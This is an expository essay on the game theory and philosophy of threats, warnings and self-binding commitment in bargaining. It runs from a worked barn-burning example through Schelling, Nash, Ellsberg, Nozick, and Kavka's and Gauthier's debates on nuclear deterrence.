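# Threats, warnings and self-binding dispositions in bargaining between transparent agents

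## Threats, credibility and transparency: the basic ideas

In bargaining, a threat is a statement that one will harm both sides unless the other side gives way. A union's strike threat and a state's threat of nuclear retaliation are often of this kind. Economists and philosophers have studied threats closely since the 1950s because it is puzzling why anyone should believe them. The person who threatens hopes never to act, and if the threat fails, acting only adds a loss. One answer is that some people carry out their threats however much it hurts them, and others who can see this may give way. A small example shows how this works and where problems begin.

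### The harvest example

Two farmers, A and B, store their harvests in the same barn. Each owns 10 sacks. A says to B, "Sign over six of your sacks to me, or I will burn down the barn." If B signs, A has 16 sacks and B has 4. If the barn burns, neither has anything.

A game tree is a diagram of who chooses when, and of what each ending is worth to each player. This one has three decision points:

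1. A makes the demand or keeps quiet. If she keeps quiet, both keep their 10.
2. B, who has heard the demand, signs or refuses. If he signs, A gets 16 and B gets 4.
3. If B has refused, A burns the barn or leaves it alone. Burning gives 0 to each, and leaving it gives 10 to each.

The standard way to solve such a tree is backward induction, starting with the last choice and working back to the first. At the last choice, A leaves the barn alone because that gives her 10 rather than 0. One step earlier, B can foresee this, so he refuses, because refusing brings him 10 and signing only 4. At the start, A can foresee that her threat is empty and that making the demand will leave her with the same 10 sacks as staying silent.

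In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) describes a general problem with threats. If a threat is valuable only for its influence on the other player, there is no general reason to expect the threatener to want to carry it out once the other player has acted.

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan, covering every point at which a player might have to choose, including points that play never reaches. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own. In one Nash equilibrium of the harvest game, A plans to make the demand and to burn the barn if B refuses, and B plans to sign. Given A's plan, B gets 4 by signing and 0 by refusing. Given B's plan, A gets 16, the most she can get. Neither has any reason to change, even though B is giving in to a threat that A would not carry out if he refused.

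Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes cases like this. A subgame is, roughly, a part of the tree that starts at one decision point and contains everything that could follow. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches (Weisstein, *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*). After a refusal, the harvest subgame consists of a single choice by A, who gets 0 from burning the barn and 10 from leaving it alone. Burning is not an equilibrium of that subgame, so the equilibrium with the successful threat is excluded. In every equilibrium that remains, A would leave the barn alone, B would refuse, and each keeps 10 sacks.

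The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965. Myerson traces Selten's interest in the problem partly to Thomas Schelling's 1960 book on bargaining and deterrence. Game theorists of the 1950s had tended to reduce games to tables of complete plans, which hid the timing of moves. That timing determines whether A's threat is credible.

### The same words as a warning

Suppose we change only A's payoff from burning the barn. A merchant has offered her the equivalent of 12 sacks for the bare plot under it, provided that she clears the plot by tomorrow. Burning the barn now gives A 12 and still gives B 0. At the last decision point, A would burn it, because 12 is more than 10. B sees that refusing will bring him 0 and signing will bring him 4, so he signs. A has said the same sentence as before, but this time it works, and she has not had to bind herself or build a reputation.

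In this version A would have burned the barn even if she had said nothing, since 12 is more than 10. Her statement therefore raises her payoff from 12 to 16 and B's from 0 to 4. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, suggests the word "warning" for statements that truthfully tell the listener what the speaker already has an incentive to do.

A threat is a statement that the speaker will do X unless the hearer does Y, where doing X would be worse for both. A warning has the same form, but doing X would be worse only for the hearer. The difference lies in the payoffs, so the wording alone can't show whether a statement is a threat or a warning. Either is credible when the hearer believes it because the speaker will have a motive, or a settled disposition, to act as announced.

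Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, contain a close parallel from international relations. A challenger can escalate a dispute, the defender can then resist or capitulate, and a challenger who meets resistance can attack or back down. The challenger loses 10 by backing down. A "weak" challenger would lose 12 in a war, so he would back down. The defender therefore resists, and the weak challenger never escalates. A "tough" challenger would lose only 1 in a war, so he would attack. The defender therefore capitulates and loses 10, rather than fight and lose 15.

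Both versions have the same three Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. Those equilibria alone don't distinguish the bluffer from the challenger who means it, but backward induction does. War never breaks out in either version, because the defender knows which challenger she faces. Slantchev points out that real defenders usually don't know this, and the same lack of knowledge matters for the farmers.

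B also has to believe that A will spare the barn if he signs. The sacks stay inside until spring, so she could still burn it after he has signed. Doing so would leave her with 0 instead of 16 in the original version, and 12 instead of 16 with the merchant's offer, so in both cases B can believe she will spare it. But if the merchant had offered 17, A would burn the barn whether or not B signed, and he would have no reason to sign.

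Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, gives the general rule that the deterrent value of a threatened punishment is proportional to the probability of punishment after bad behaviour minus its probability after good behaviour. An adversary who expects punishment either way has nothing to gain by complying. A threatener therefore usually wants others to be able to predict her response, unlike a general planning a surprise attack.

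### Commitment

Without the merchant, A can still make her threat credible if she changes her own situation before B answers. Suppose she hands her plough to the village priest, with instructions to give it away if B refuses and the barn is still standing the next morning. If the plough is worth 8 sacks, the threat still fails. After a refusal, she would get 2 (10 minus 8) by leaving the barn alone and 0 by burning it, so she would leave it alone, and B knows that. If the plough is worth 11 sacks, leaving the barn alone would bring her minus 1. She would burn it, so B signs, and A gets her plough back along with his six sacks.

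This is a commitment, a step that removes or penalises one's own later options in order to change what others expect. The penalty has to exceed everything A would lose by carrying out the threat, which here is 10 sacks. Once A has put up a large enough penalty, her position resembles the one with the merchant, because by the time B answers, A has a motive to burn the barn. Schelling observes that telling the other side about a commitment already made is "in effect" a warning.

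B has to know about the plough, and A must not be able to take it back. Slantchev (2014), in a second lecture of *National Security Strategy*, states explicitly that the step must be observable and irreversible. The plot of the film *Dr. Strangelove* depends on a failure of the first condition. The Soviets build a doomsday machine that would retaliate automatically, but they do not tell the Americans about it.

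Slantchev also calculates what a successful commitment can be worth. Two players each decide whether to escalate a crisis. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, that player gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium in which each escalates with a probability of one in five, each loses 0.2 on average. But if one player first visibly destroys its own option of backing down, the opponent must choose between escalating, which loses 5, and backing down, which loses 1. The opponent therefore backs down, and the committed player gains 1.

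### Dispositions that others can read

Suppose instead that there is no merchant or priest, and A is simply a person who carries out her threats. She has a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. The payoffs are the original ones. A knows that she would have 10 sacks if she left the barn alone and nothing if she burned it, but she would still burn it if B refused. If B knows this about her, he compares 4 with 0 and signs. A ends up with 16 sacks, and she loses nothing by having the disposition because B doesn't refuse.

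Backward induction gave a different answer because it assumes that every player takes the option that is better for them at every point. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls such a person never self-denying, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. A was never self-denying in the first version, which is why she ended up without the six sacks.

A might care so much about keeping her word that her payoff from burning the barn is not really 0. But if that payoff is above 10, her threat becomes a warning and the puzzle no longer arises. The interesting case is an A who burns the barn knowing that she will go hungry.

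The outcome now depends on what B can see. Game theory traditionally treats players as opaque to one another. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes this as the assumption that if one player changes strategy, the change does not affect what the others choose. A person is transparent if others can read her dispositions and intentions with certainty, and translucent if they can read them more reliably than chance but not with certainty. *Translucent Players* (2016) measures translucency as a player's degree of belief that the others can see what he intends.

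If A is opaque, B can judge her threat only by his general opinion of people who make such demands. Suppose he thinks that a fraction q of them carry out their threats. Refusing is then worth 10 × (1 − q) to him on average, and signing is worth 4, so he signs only if q is above 0.6. If it is, an A who is never self-denying can bluff and collect 16 sacks at no risk. If q is lower, an A who would burn the barn makes her demand, B refuses, and she burns it. Her disposition does not help her, because B cannot tell her from a bluffer.

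Transparency reverses this. It rules out bluffing, so a never self-denying A is stuck with her 10 sacks. She cannot do better by resolving, just for today, to burn the barn if B refuses, because she knows she would abandon the resolve at the last decision point. Parfit argues, in discussing promises, that people cannot decide to do what they know they will not do. An A who really is disposed to carry out her threats, however, can now show it. Parfit remarks that someone who carries out threats should welcome infallible lie detectors.

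For translucent people the answer depends on how good the reading is. Suppose that half of those who make the demand would carry it out, that the rest are bluffing, and that B reads either kind correctly with the same probability. He signs when a reading that A is serious is more than 60 per cent reliable. The average number of sacks that A can expect after making the demand is then:

| How often B reads A correctly | A would burn the barn | A is bluffing |
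|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0 | 10 |
| 65% | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| 80% | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| 100% | 16 | 10 |

The two kinds of A do equally well when B is right about 73 per cent of the time. Below that, the bluffer does better, since she gains from B's mistakes and loses nothing when he recognises the bluff. The exact figure is specific to this example, but B may well need to do more than beat chance for the disposition to be worth having.

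### Two questions

So far B has been never self-denying, so he gives in whenever that is better for him. Suppose instead that he never gives in to threats, even when ignoring them leaves him worse off. If A makes her demand, he refuses, she burns the barn, and both end up with nothing. If she can see in advance what he is like, she makes no demand and both keep their 10 sacks. The first question is whether being disposed to carry out threats benefits the person who has the disposition. The answer depends on what other people are like, and Parfit works out how for a whole population.

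The second question is whether it is rational for A to act on her disposition when it has benefited her overall but fails on a particular day. Suppose B has refused, perhaps because he misread A. If she burns the barn, she will lose 10 sacks and still not get B's six.

The philosopher David Gauthier considered the parallel question about cooperation. As MacIntosh summarises his argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards people who are similarly disposed, because having it is beneficial, and once one has acquired it, it is rational to act on it. Parfit accepts that it can be rational to give oneself a useful disposition but denies that it follows that acting on it is rational. If the inference does hold, A has a reason to burn the barn that does not appear in the game tree. If it fails, she may have been right to become the kind of person who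 burns barns, but she would still be acting irrationally by burning this one.

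## 1956 to 1969: Schelling separates threats from warnings

Thomas Schelling joined the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, in 1948, and later reviewed aid proposals for the White House. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) argues that aid negotiations, more than the struggle with the Soviet Union, prompted "An Essay on Bargaining", which Schelling published in 1956 and reprinted as chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*. Allies negotiating over aid all want an agreement but disagree about its terms, and economic theory at the time did not determine which agreement they would reach.

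Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, especially ways for a bargainer to limit his own options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller knows this, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Merely saying that he will go no higher achieves nothing. But suppose he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Buying at $16,500 would then cost him $21,500 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

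In the 1956 essay, Schelling still uses the word "threat" for two different things. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked is only communicating incentives he already has. Someone who threatens a ruinous strike over a few cents is announcing an act he would have no incentive to perform. In chapter 5, Schelling calls the first a warning and the second a threat. A threat asserts that one will do, in some contingency, what one "would manifestly prefer not to do" when the time came. His example of a warning, in a footnote, is a landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police, as he would have every reason to do. If the landowner says he will shoot, he is making a threat.

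Schelling wants separate words for threats and warnings because a warning does so little. If the trespasser already knows that the landowner would call the police, the statement is superfluous and doesn't count as a move in the game. If he doesn't know, the statement gives him true information, and both of them are better off when he leaves. The landowner may still have trouble proving that he means it, which Schelling thinks is the main similarity between warnings and threats.

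### Two stages

In the same footnote, Schelling remarks that announcing an existing commitment is in effect a warning. He describes threatening as a process that often takes two steps, in which the speaker first changes her own incentives and then tells the other side. If A has already handed her plough to the priest, she is at the second step and is only reporting a fact.

An A who has left nothing with the priest and is simply a person who carries out her threats is harder to classify. She would still lose 10 sacks by burning the barn, so by Schelling's definition she is making a threat. Yet if B can see her disposition, he learns something true about what will happen, just as he would from a warning. If people always follow their incentives, a hearer has no reason to believe an announcement that goes against the speaker's incentives. But he does have a reason if he can see that the speaker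 is disposed to carry it out even without a penalty for backing down.

Even so, her statement differs from the one she makes when the merchant wants the plot. This A carries out her threats, but she has no tendency to burn the barn until she has threatened to, so B can safely refuse her anything before she speaks. She commits herself and announces it at the same time, and she could have kept quiet. A vengeful A who would burn the barn after any refusal, whether or not she had threatened to, would be closer to giving a warning.

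In chapter 2, Schelling imagines a cult whose members treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and everyone knows who belongs. A buyer from the cult who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has made a final offer, while a seller from outside who answers "$19,000" is only bargaining. Membership is therefore an advantage in bargaining. If both belong, the first to say the words wins. But if they bargain by post, their letters may cross, leaving both bound to positions that rule out a sale.

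Schelling also quotes a nineteenth-century history of India on the Bhats and Chárans, bards who guaranteed agreements and escorted treasure. A bard who was robbed or cheated would gash his own limbs and, if that failed, stab himself in the heart. According to the history, the bards never hesitated to die, and the fear of being guilty of a bard's death usually made the offender give in.

### Threats as conditional commitments

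The house buyer's bet is an unconditional commitment. He won't pay more than $16,000 whatever the seller does, and in effect he has moved first. A threat commits the speaker to reacting in a certain way, so it works only if the other party has to act first, or if the speaker can make the other party promise in advance how he will act. Schelling notes that a robber whose rich victim has no money on him needs a hostage while he waits to be paid.

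Schelling shows the difference between threats and warnings with a game between two players, Row and Column. Column moves first and picks I or II. Row sees this and answers with i or ii. If Column picks I and Row answers i, Row gets 1 and Column gets 2. If Row answers ii instead, both get 0. If Column picks II and Row answers i, Column gets 1 and Row gets more than 1, assumed here to be 2. Without threats, Column picks I, knowing that Row will answer i to get 1 rather than 0.

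Row wants Column to pick II, but he can't achieve this with an unconditional commitment. If he binds himself to i, Column picks I and gets 2. If he binds himself to ii, he rules out the outcome he wants. He needs to commit to answering I with ii and II with i. Column then gets 0 from I and 1 from II, so he picks II.

Half of Row's commitment takes care of itself, since he will want to play i once Column has picked II. In another of Schelling's games it does not, and the threat fails unless Row adds a promise:

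| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| Row answers i | Row 2, Column 5 | Row 4, Column 4 |
| Row answers ii | Row 1, Column 1 | Row 5, Column 0 |

Without a threat or promise, Row would answer I with i and II with ii. Column foresees this and picks I, which gives him 5 and Row 2. Suppose Row now threatens to answer I with ii. Column would get only 1 from I, but he would get 0 from II, because Row would still answer II with ii to get 5. Column therefore still picks I. To change Column's choice, Row must also promise to answer II with i, getting 4 instead of 5. Column then picks II, because it gives him 4 and I would give him only 1. Row also gets 4, up from 2.

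Schelling gives the example of spies and conspirators. Threatening to hunt them down whatever the expense is not enough to make them give themselves up, because whoever made the threat would be unlikely to spare them once they came forward. One must also promise them immunity. Similarly, a disposition to carry out threats is of limited use to someone if nobody trusts her not to carry them out even after she gets what she asked for.

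### "This will hurt you more than it hurts me"

In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa held that a threat is plausible only if the speaker can truthfully say these words. Schelling argues that this is wrong. Column decides by comparing his own payoffs from I and II, so Row's losses do not affect his choice. Schelling compares the first matrix with another in which Column has the same preferences but Row would suffer far more from carrying out the threat. Column's best choice is the same in both. Schelling also imagines someone at breakfast who wants the last slice of toast and threatens to shoot himself if he doesn't get it, which would ruin his companion's new suit. Schelling argues that the companion will decide just as he would if the threat were only to throw scrambled eggs, as long as he knows that the speaker has left himself no choice but to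 carry it out.

Row's losses do affect how hard it is for him to arrange this, because they determine how large a penalty he needs. Schelling gives a three-by-three game in which either player could profit from a threat. Row would need a penalty of more than 3 to make his threat credible, and Column would need more than 4. If the only available penalty is 3.5, Row can threaten and Column can't. Luce and Raiffa's test picks out the wrong player here, because carrying out either threat would hurt Row more than Column.

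Slantchev makes the same point with numbers loosely based on the Cuban missile crisis. The United States blockades the island. If the Soviet Union runs the blockade and the Americans fight, they lose 10 and the Soviets lose 5. If the Americans let it through, they lose 15. The Soviets lose 2 by staying away. They can see that the Americans would fight, and they prefer losing 2 to losing 5, so they stay away, although war would be twice as costly for the other side. (Once the blockade is in place the Americans are strictly giving a warning, since they would rather fight than let it fail.)

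Schelling partly concedes the other view, because a fully committed threat may still fail if the hearer makes a mistake, and the speaker then has to carry it out at a loss to herself. In the harvest example, A gains six sacks if B signs and loses 10 if he doesn't, so a binding threat is worth making only if the chance of a refusal is below 37.5 per cent. If she had first moved four of her sacks to her cousin's loft, she would lose only six by burning the barn, and she could accept a chance of up to 50 per cent. A person who loses less by acting on her threats can reasonably make them to less reliable people. But even here A compares her own possible loss and gain, and B's loss matters only because it affects what he is likely to do.

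### Ways of binding oneself, and of getting out

Most of chapter 2 is about how bargainers can bind themselves. The buyer's bet and staking one's reputation in public both create a penalty for backing down. Union leaders sometimes stir up their members before wage talks, so that the leaders would lose their positions if they came back with less than they had demanded.

A penalty that depends on a contract can fail because the person owed it can waive it. The seller of the house can point out to the man who took the bet that he will collect nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000, and offer him a small payment to release the buyer. He may well accept, and the haggling over the price then starts again. Schelling concludes that such a bet mostly moves the negotiation to another person, in the hope that he will be harder to reach or have less reason to give way.

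One can also hand the decision to someone who would want to punish. Schelling mentions giving the authority to sadists and letting an insurance company handle one's claims. A motorist may not find it worth suing over a dent, but a company that deals with thousands of such claims has to keep up its reputation for suing.

Another tactic is to give up the last move, so that only the other side can still prevent the damage. A driver who is visibly going too fast to stop leaves the other driver to brake. In May 1957, striking Japanese railway workers sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and halted 192 trains. Schelling suggests that the engine driver could respond by setting the throttle to slow, climbing down from the cab in full view, walking through the station and getting back on when the train catches up. The strikers could forestall this by locking themselves to the rails and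 throwing away the key, but they would have to let him know before he got off.

If a threat fails in spite of all this, both sides would like to undo the commitment before the speaker acts on it, because she has nothing more to gain from it and the hearer doesn't want to suffer. They may not be able to, particularly if the speaker has staked her reputation with the hearer himself. The commitment is even harder to undo when the speaker's own character binds her, because there is no third party to pay off and no contract to reinterpret.

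Schelling also considers how the potential victim, B, can protect himself. B can carry out the act before anyone threatens him over it, or make himself unreachable. He can also appear too obstinate to heed a threat, and real obstinacy may serve him best because it is more convincing. But he has to show it before A gives the priest her plough, because after that his stubbornness only leads to the barn being burned. This is an early description of a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, and of the risk he runs if others don't recognise him as one.

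### Nash's threats

The mathematician John Nash had modelled threats differently in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953). In its two-stage game, each player first commits himself to a threat, which is what he will do if they fail to agree, and then they bargain. The two threats determine each player's disagreement payoff, which is what he gets without a deal. The solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over these payoffs. If they are dividing something both value equally, such as sacks of grain, each gets his disagreement payoff plus half of whatever remains.

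Suppose only A can make a threat, and she commits herself to burning the barn if they don't agree. The point of disagreement falls from 10 sacks each to 0 each. That leaves 20 sacks to divide, so each gets 10, as before. The threat gains her nothing because the fire would hurt both equally. If four of her sacks are in her cousin's loft, the point of disagreement is 4 for A and 0 for B. The remaining 16 sacks are split evenly, so A gets 12. In this model relative damage does matter, because A gains half the amount by which B's loss exceeds her own.

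The same threat brings A 16 sacks in Schelling's account because she has committed to burning the barn unless she gets six sacks. Nash's A has committed only to burning it if there is no deal, so she remains free to accept any deal. Schelling explains in a footnote that Nash's players can always escape their commitments by reaching an agreement, so a commitment can only shift the point from which they bargain. He adds that Luce and Raiffa assume this kind of threat in one of their examples, which may help to explain why relative damage seemed so important to them.

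Both versions of the barn threat work only if A would carry them out, and Nash's theory assumed that she would. Myerson notes that Selten acknowledged, four years after Schelling's book, that cooperative game theory had assumed such commitment problems away. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) provide a firmer foundation for Nash's solution and extend the reasoning to players who meet indefinitely and can sign contracts. They remark that enforcing threats is much less problematic there than in Nash's one-off setting.

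### How sure does the victim have to be?

In his matrices, Schelling usually has Column either believe the threat or not. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young economist at Harvard, treated belief as a matter of degree. In a lecture in Boston on 10 March 1959, which RAND later printed as Ellsberg (1968), *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, he described a game in which the victim resists or complies and the blackmailer then accepts this or punishes. Because punishing is usually costly, the threat is inherently somewhat implausible, but the blackmailer only has to make it plausible enough for the victim to comply.

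One of Ellsberg's examples was a "little old lady" who walked into a bank in December 1958 with a glass of colourless liquid. As Slate (2013) retells the story, she told the teller in a note that it was acid and that she would splash it on the teller unless she got what she wanted. The liquid might have been water, but the teller had to decide how large a risk of acid to accept.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gives the name "critical risk" to the probability at which a decision-maker is indifferent between two such options. He defines it for a government that is deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack before its opponent does, but the arithmetic carries over to blackmail. Let r be what the victim gets by resisting without punishment, p what he gets by resisting and being punished, and c what he gets by complying. If the chance of punishment is q, resisting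 is worth (1 − q) × r + q × p on average. Setting this equal to c gives

critical risk = (r − c) / (r − p).

Suppose the teller counts handing over the money as a loss of 1, the acid as a loss of 100, and refusing an empty threat as no loss. The critical risk is then 1 / 100, so she should hand over the money if she thinks there is more than a one per cent chance that the lady has acid and will throw it. B's critical risk is (10 − 4) / (10 − 0), or 0.6, the threshold he used when he could not read A. It falls if A asks for less, so a demand for two sacks, which leaves him with 8, has a critical risk of only 0.2. If B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A would burn the barn, A can get almost three sacks out of him but not six.

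A disposition to carry out threats can therefore benefit the threatener even if the victim isn't certain of it, as long as the demand is small compared with the harm. The same is true of bluffing. A blackmailer wants the victim's critical risk to be low, so that the victim gives in on slight evidence that the threat is real. In the nuclear case, Ellsberg wanted the critical risk to be high, so that neither government would attack just because it suspected the other was about to. One way to raise it is to protect the forces that would strike back, which makes attacking first look nearly as bad as being attacked.

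In the lecture, Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The blackmailer can bind himself irrevocably or put up a forfeit, as in Schelling. He can also leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the blackmailer to do, or he can appear irrational or, like Hitler, be irrational. Schelling observes that irrationality can protect a victim too, since threats often fail to control madmen and small children. Parfit later used Schelling's case of a man facing an armed robber to make the same point. Ellsberg concludes that blackmail is an art with no formula for success, because the payoffs and risks exist in the victim's mind.

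### What would have happened otherwise

Schelling's distinction depends on what the speaker would prefer to do. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in his essay "Coercion" (1969), focused instead on the hearer. Roughly, a speaker makes a threat if the announced consequence would leave the hearer worse off than in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it would leave the hearer better off.

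"Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, and Nozick saw that these may differ. His example is a slave whose owner beats him every morning. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave could predict, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. Nozick's solution is to compare the proposal with whichever of the two courses of events the hearer would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the owner is making a threat.

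Nozick's rule and Schelling's give different answers in the case of A and the merchant. A will burn the barn for the price of the plot whatever B thinks, so in Schelling's terms she is warning him. B could even regard her as offering to save four of his sacks. But she has no right to burn his grain, and he would much prefer that she leave it alone, so by Nozick's rule she is threatening him. B can use Schelling's classification to judge whether A has a motive to do what she says, and Nozick's to help judge whether she is coercing him.

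The law can't always settle what counts as normal. *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* (1996) addresses how someone can commit blackmail by threatening a legal act. A man can legally tell a wife about her husband's affair, but he may break the law if he asks the husband for money to keep quiet.

The same problem arises in ordinary trade. Suppose A owns the barn and has always let B store his grain there for free, while B has kept watch at night. This year she says, "Give me two sacks or take your grain elsewhere." If he left, he would lose grain to the rain and she would lose her watchman. She is threatening him if the default is last year's arrangement, but selling him storage if the default is no arrangement. The Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* uses a game tree to show how hard it is to tell the two apart. In a true threat, surrendering must be worse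 than the default for the victim, and carrying out the threat must be worse than the default for the extorter. Both conditions depend on the default, which is built into the game tree as an assumption.

One candidate is the no-threat baseline, which is what would have happened if no threat had been possible. It works for the slave-owner only if he doesn't beat the slave for some other reason, and for the merchant only if we know why he came. He may have wanted the plot and approached A himself, or A may have looked for a buyer because she knew that an offer of 12 sacks would frighten B into signing. In the second case, if threats had been impossible, there would have been no offer and the barn would have been safe. B sees the same merchant and hears the same sentence in both cases, so a policy of heeding warnings and refusing threats is hard to follow.

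## 1978 to 1984: Nuclear deterrence and intentions it would be pointless to carry out

Strategists of the 1950s could see that an all-out nuclear war would be suicidal, but many of them still thought it rational to threaten one. As Kroon (1996) describes their reasoning in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, a threat of massive retaliation was rational if it was probably both necessary and sufficient to prevent an attack, since then nobody would have to carry it out. When both superpowers made such threats, the policy became known as mutual assured destruction.

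If the threat to retaliate fails, it is too late to prevent the attack, and retaliating would kill millions more people. Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, argues that retaliation would not even serve the interests of the country that retaliated. A is in a similar position in the harvest example once B has refused. She could have bluffed, but a government whose bluff would leak has to intend to carry out its threat.

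### Kavka's special deterrent situation

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) turned this into a problem about intentions. He imagines a superpower whose government sees the threat of retaliation as its only reliable protection against a nuclear attack. The threat will work if the government intends to carry it out, but spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. The government knows that if an attack came, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

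Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. Someone is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes that four conditions hold:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
2. Having this intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. Both harms are very large, and the threatened harm is roughly as large as the offence or smaller.
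4. If the offence occurred anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

Kavka revised the third condition when he reprinted the essay in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). He replaced the comparison of the two harms with a requirement that a utilitarian calculation, which adds up the expected gains and losses of everyone affected, strongly favour having the intention. This takes account of probabilities, so it may be worth threatening something worse than the offence if the threat is almost certain to work.

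Kavka expected few real situations to meet the first condition. Deterrence depends only on what the other side believes, so bluffing is usually an option. But bluffing works poorly for a bad liar, a group that must decide collectively, or anyone whose opponent knows them well. The problem therefore arises mainly for those who are transparent or nearly so.

### Three paradoxes

Kavka assumes that when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, one should do what the utilitarian calculation favours. He limits this assumption to cases where inaction would probably lead to serious injustice and where acting carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. It still leads him to three conclusions that contradict widely accepted moral principles:

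| Kavka's conclusion | Principle it contradicts |
|---|---|
| It can be right to form an intention to do something that would be wrong. | It is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. |
| It can be right to form an intention that no rational and morally good person could form. | An act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it. |
| It can be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself. | It is wrong to make oneself less virtuous on purpose. |

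The principle about wrongful intentions seems to cover conditional intentions too. A man who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes. Kavka replies that a deterrent intention is unusual because the person forms it to stop the condition from arising. It also has what he calls autonomous effects, which come from having the intention rather than acting on it. N's government wants the intention because of its effect on the rival, and may have no desire to kill anyone.

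It doesn't follow that a good government can form the intention to retaliate. A good person treats conclusive moral reasons as conclusive, and a rational person doesn't intend to act against reasons he regards as conclusive. Someone who is both good and rational can grit his teeth and pledge to retaliate, but Kavka counts this only as trying to form the intention, which a vengeful person could form easily.

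Schelling had suggested handing the decision to someone who would want to punish. Kavka adds that this person could be one's own future self. A good person might enter a re-education programme hoping to come out vengeful, just as a lazy but ambitious student might enrol at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. One objection is that bluffing would be more likely to work. Kavka answers that one can do both, bluffing until the re-education succeeds. He also observes that we tend to admire most the person who sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails.

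### When the intention pays

These paradoxes are about morality. There is a parallel one about rationality, and Kavka explains in the 1987 book why the moral paradoxes can arise without it. Suppose a retaliator wants revenge on the attacker and cares nothing for the bystanders who would die. Retaliating would be wrong, but it would serve her ends, so in Schelling's terms she is giving a warning. The paradox about rationality arises only if she has no interest in revenge and retaliating would be worse by her own standards.

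Suppose N's government counts an attack without retaliation as a loss of 100, and an attack with retaliation as a loss of 120. The extra 20 represents the fallout and the dead civilians, which the government cares about. If the government doesn't intend to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, so its average loss is 20. If it does intend to, the chance falls to 5 per cent and the average loss is 5 per cent of 120, or 6. Forming the intention therefore reduces the average loss by 14, although acting on it would always add 20 to the loss.

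More generally, let p be the chance of an attack without the intention and q the chance with it. Let a be the loss from an attack without retaliation and b the loss from an attack with it. If the government would certainly carry out its intention, forming it pays when

q × b < p × a.

With p at 20 per cent and a at 100, the result depends heavily on how bad retaliation would be:

| Loss from an attack with retaliation (b) | Average loss with the intention, if q is 5% | The intention pays if q is below |
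|---|---|---|
| 120 | 6 | 16.7% |
| 200 | 10 | 10% |
| 500 | 25 | 4% |

In the last row the intention prevents three-quarters of the attacks and still isn't worth forming.

A real calculation would have to include more than this. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, mentions the danger of accidental war and the psychological effects of threats on those who make and hear them. He also suspects that people choose the numbers more or less arbitrarily, and quotes a State Department official who had "never seen a calculation" after years of talk about calculated risk.

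### Gauthier's argument that retaliating is rational

David Gauthier defended retaliation in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984). On the usual view, an act is rational only if it maximises the agent's expected utility, meaning that no alternative has a better average result by the agent's own standards. Gauthier accepts that retaliating would fail this test. His argument, which MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs in more detail, runs roughly like this:

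1. Forming the intention to retaliate maximises N's expected utility.
2. It is therefore rational for N's government to form the intention.
3. It is rational to intend an act only if it would be rational to perform it.
4. It would therefore be rational for the government to retaliate if an attack came.

Many people would accept the third step but reason in the opposite direction, concluding that it is irrational to intend to retaliate because retaliating would be irrational. Kenny makes a similar argument about morality, that threatening to use nuclear weapons is wrong because using them is wrong. Gauthier instead starts from the rationality of the intention and concludes that retaliating would be rational. Kavka agrees with him that the intention is worth having, but rejects the third step.

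The reason Gauthier starts there is clear from a comparison of two kinds of people. One never acts against his own interests, so he can't deter anyone who knows him. The other chooses the most beneficial disposition and acts on it. She can deter others, and it is rational to become like her. Gauthier concludes that her acts are rational because they express a disposition that it was rational to adopt. N's government already allowed for a 5 per cent chance of attack when it formed its intention, so in his view the attack gives it no reason to reconsider.

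Some everyday threats seem to work this way. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein suggests that an earlier, legitimate threat might permit a parent to take something away from a child when doing so would otherwise be wrong. But parents usually deal with the same child again, and Kavka warns against relying on intuitions from repeated cases like criminal punishment, where carrying out one threat makes the next more credible. In a special deterrent situation, this benefit is either absent or too small to justify retaliating.

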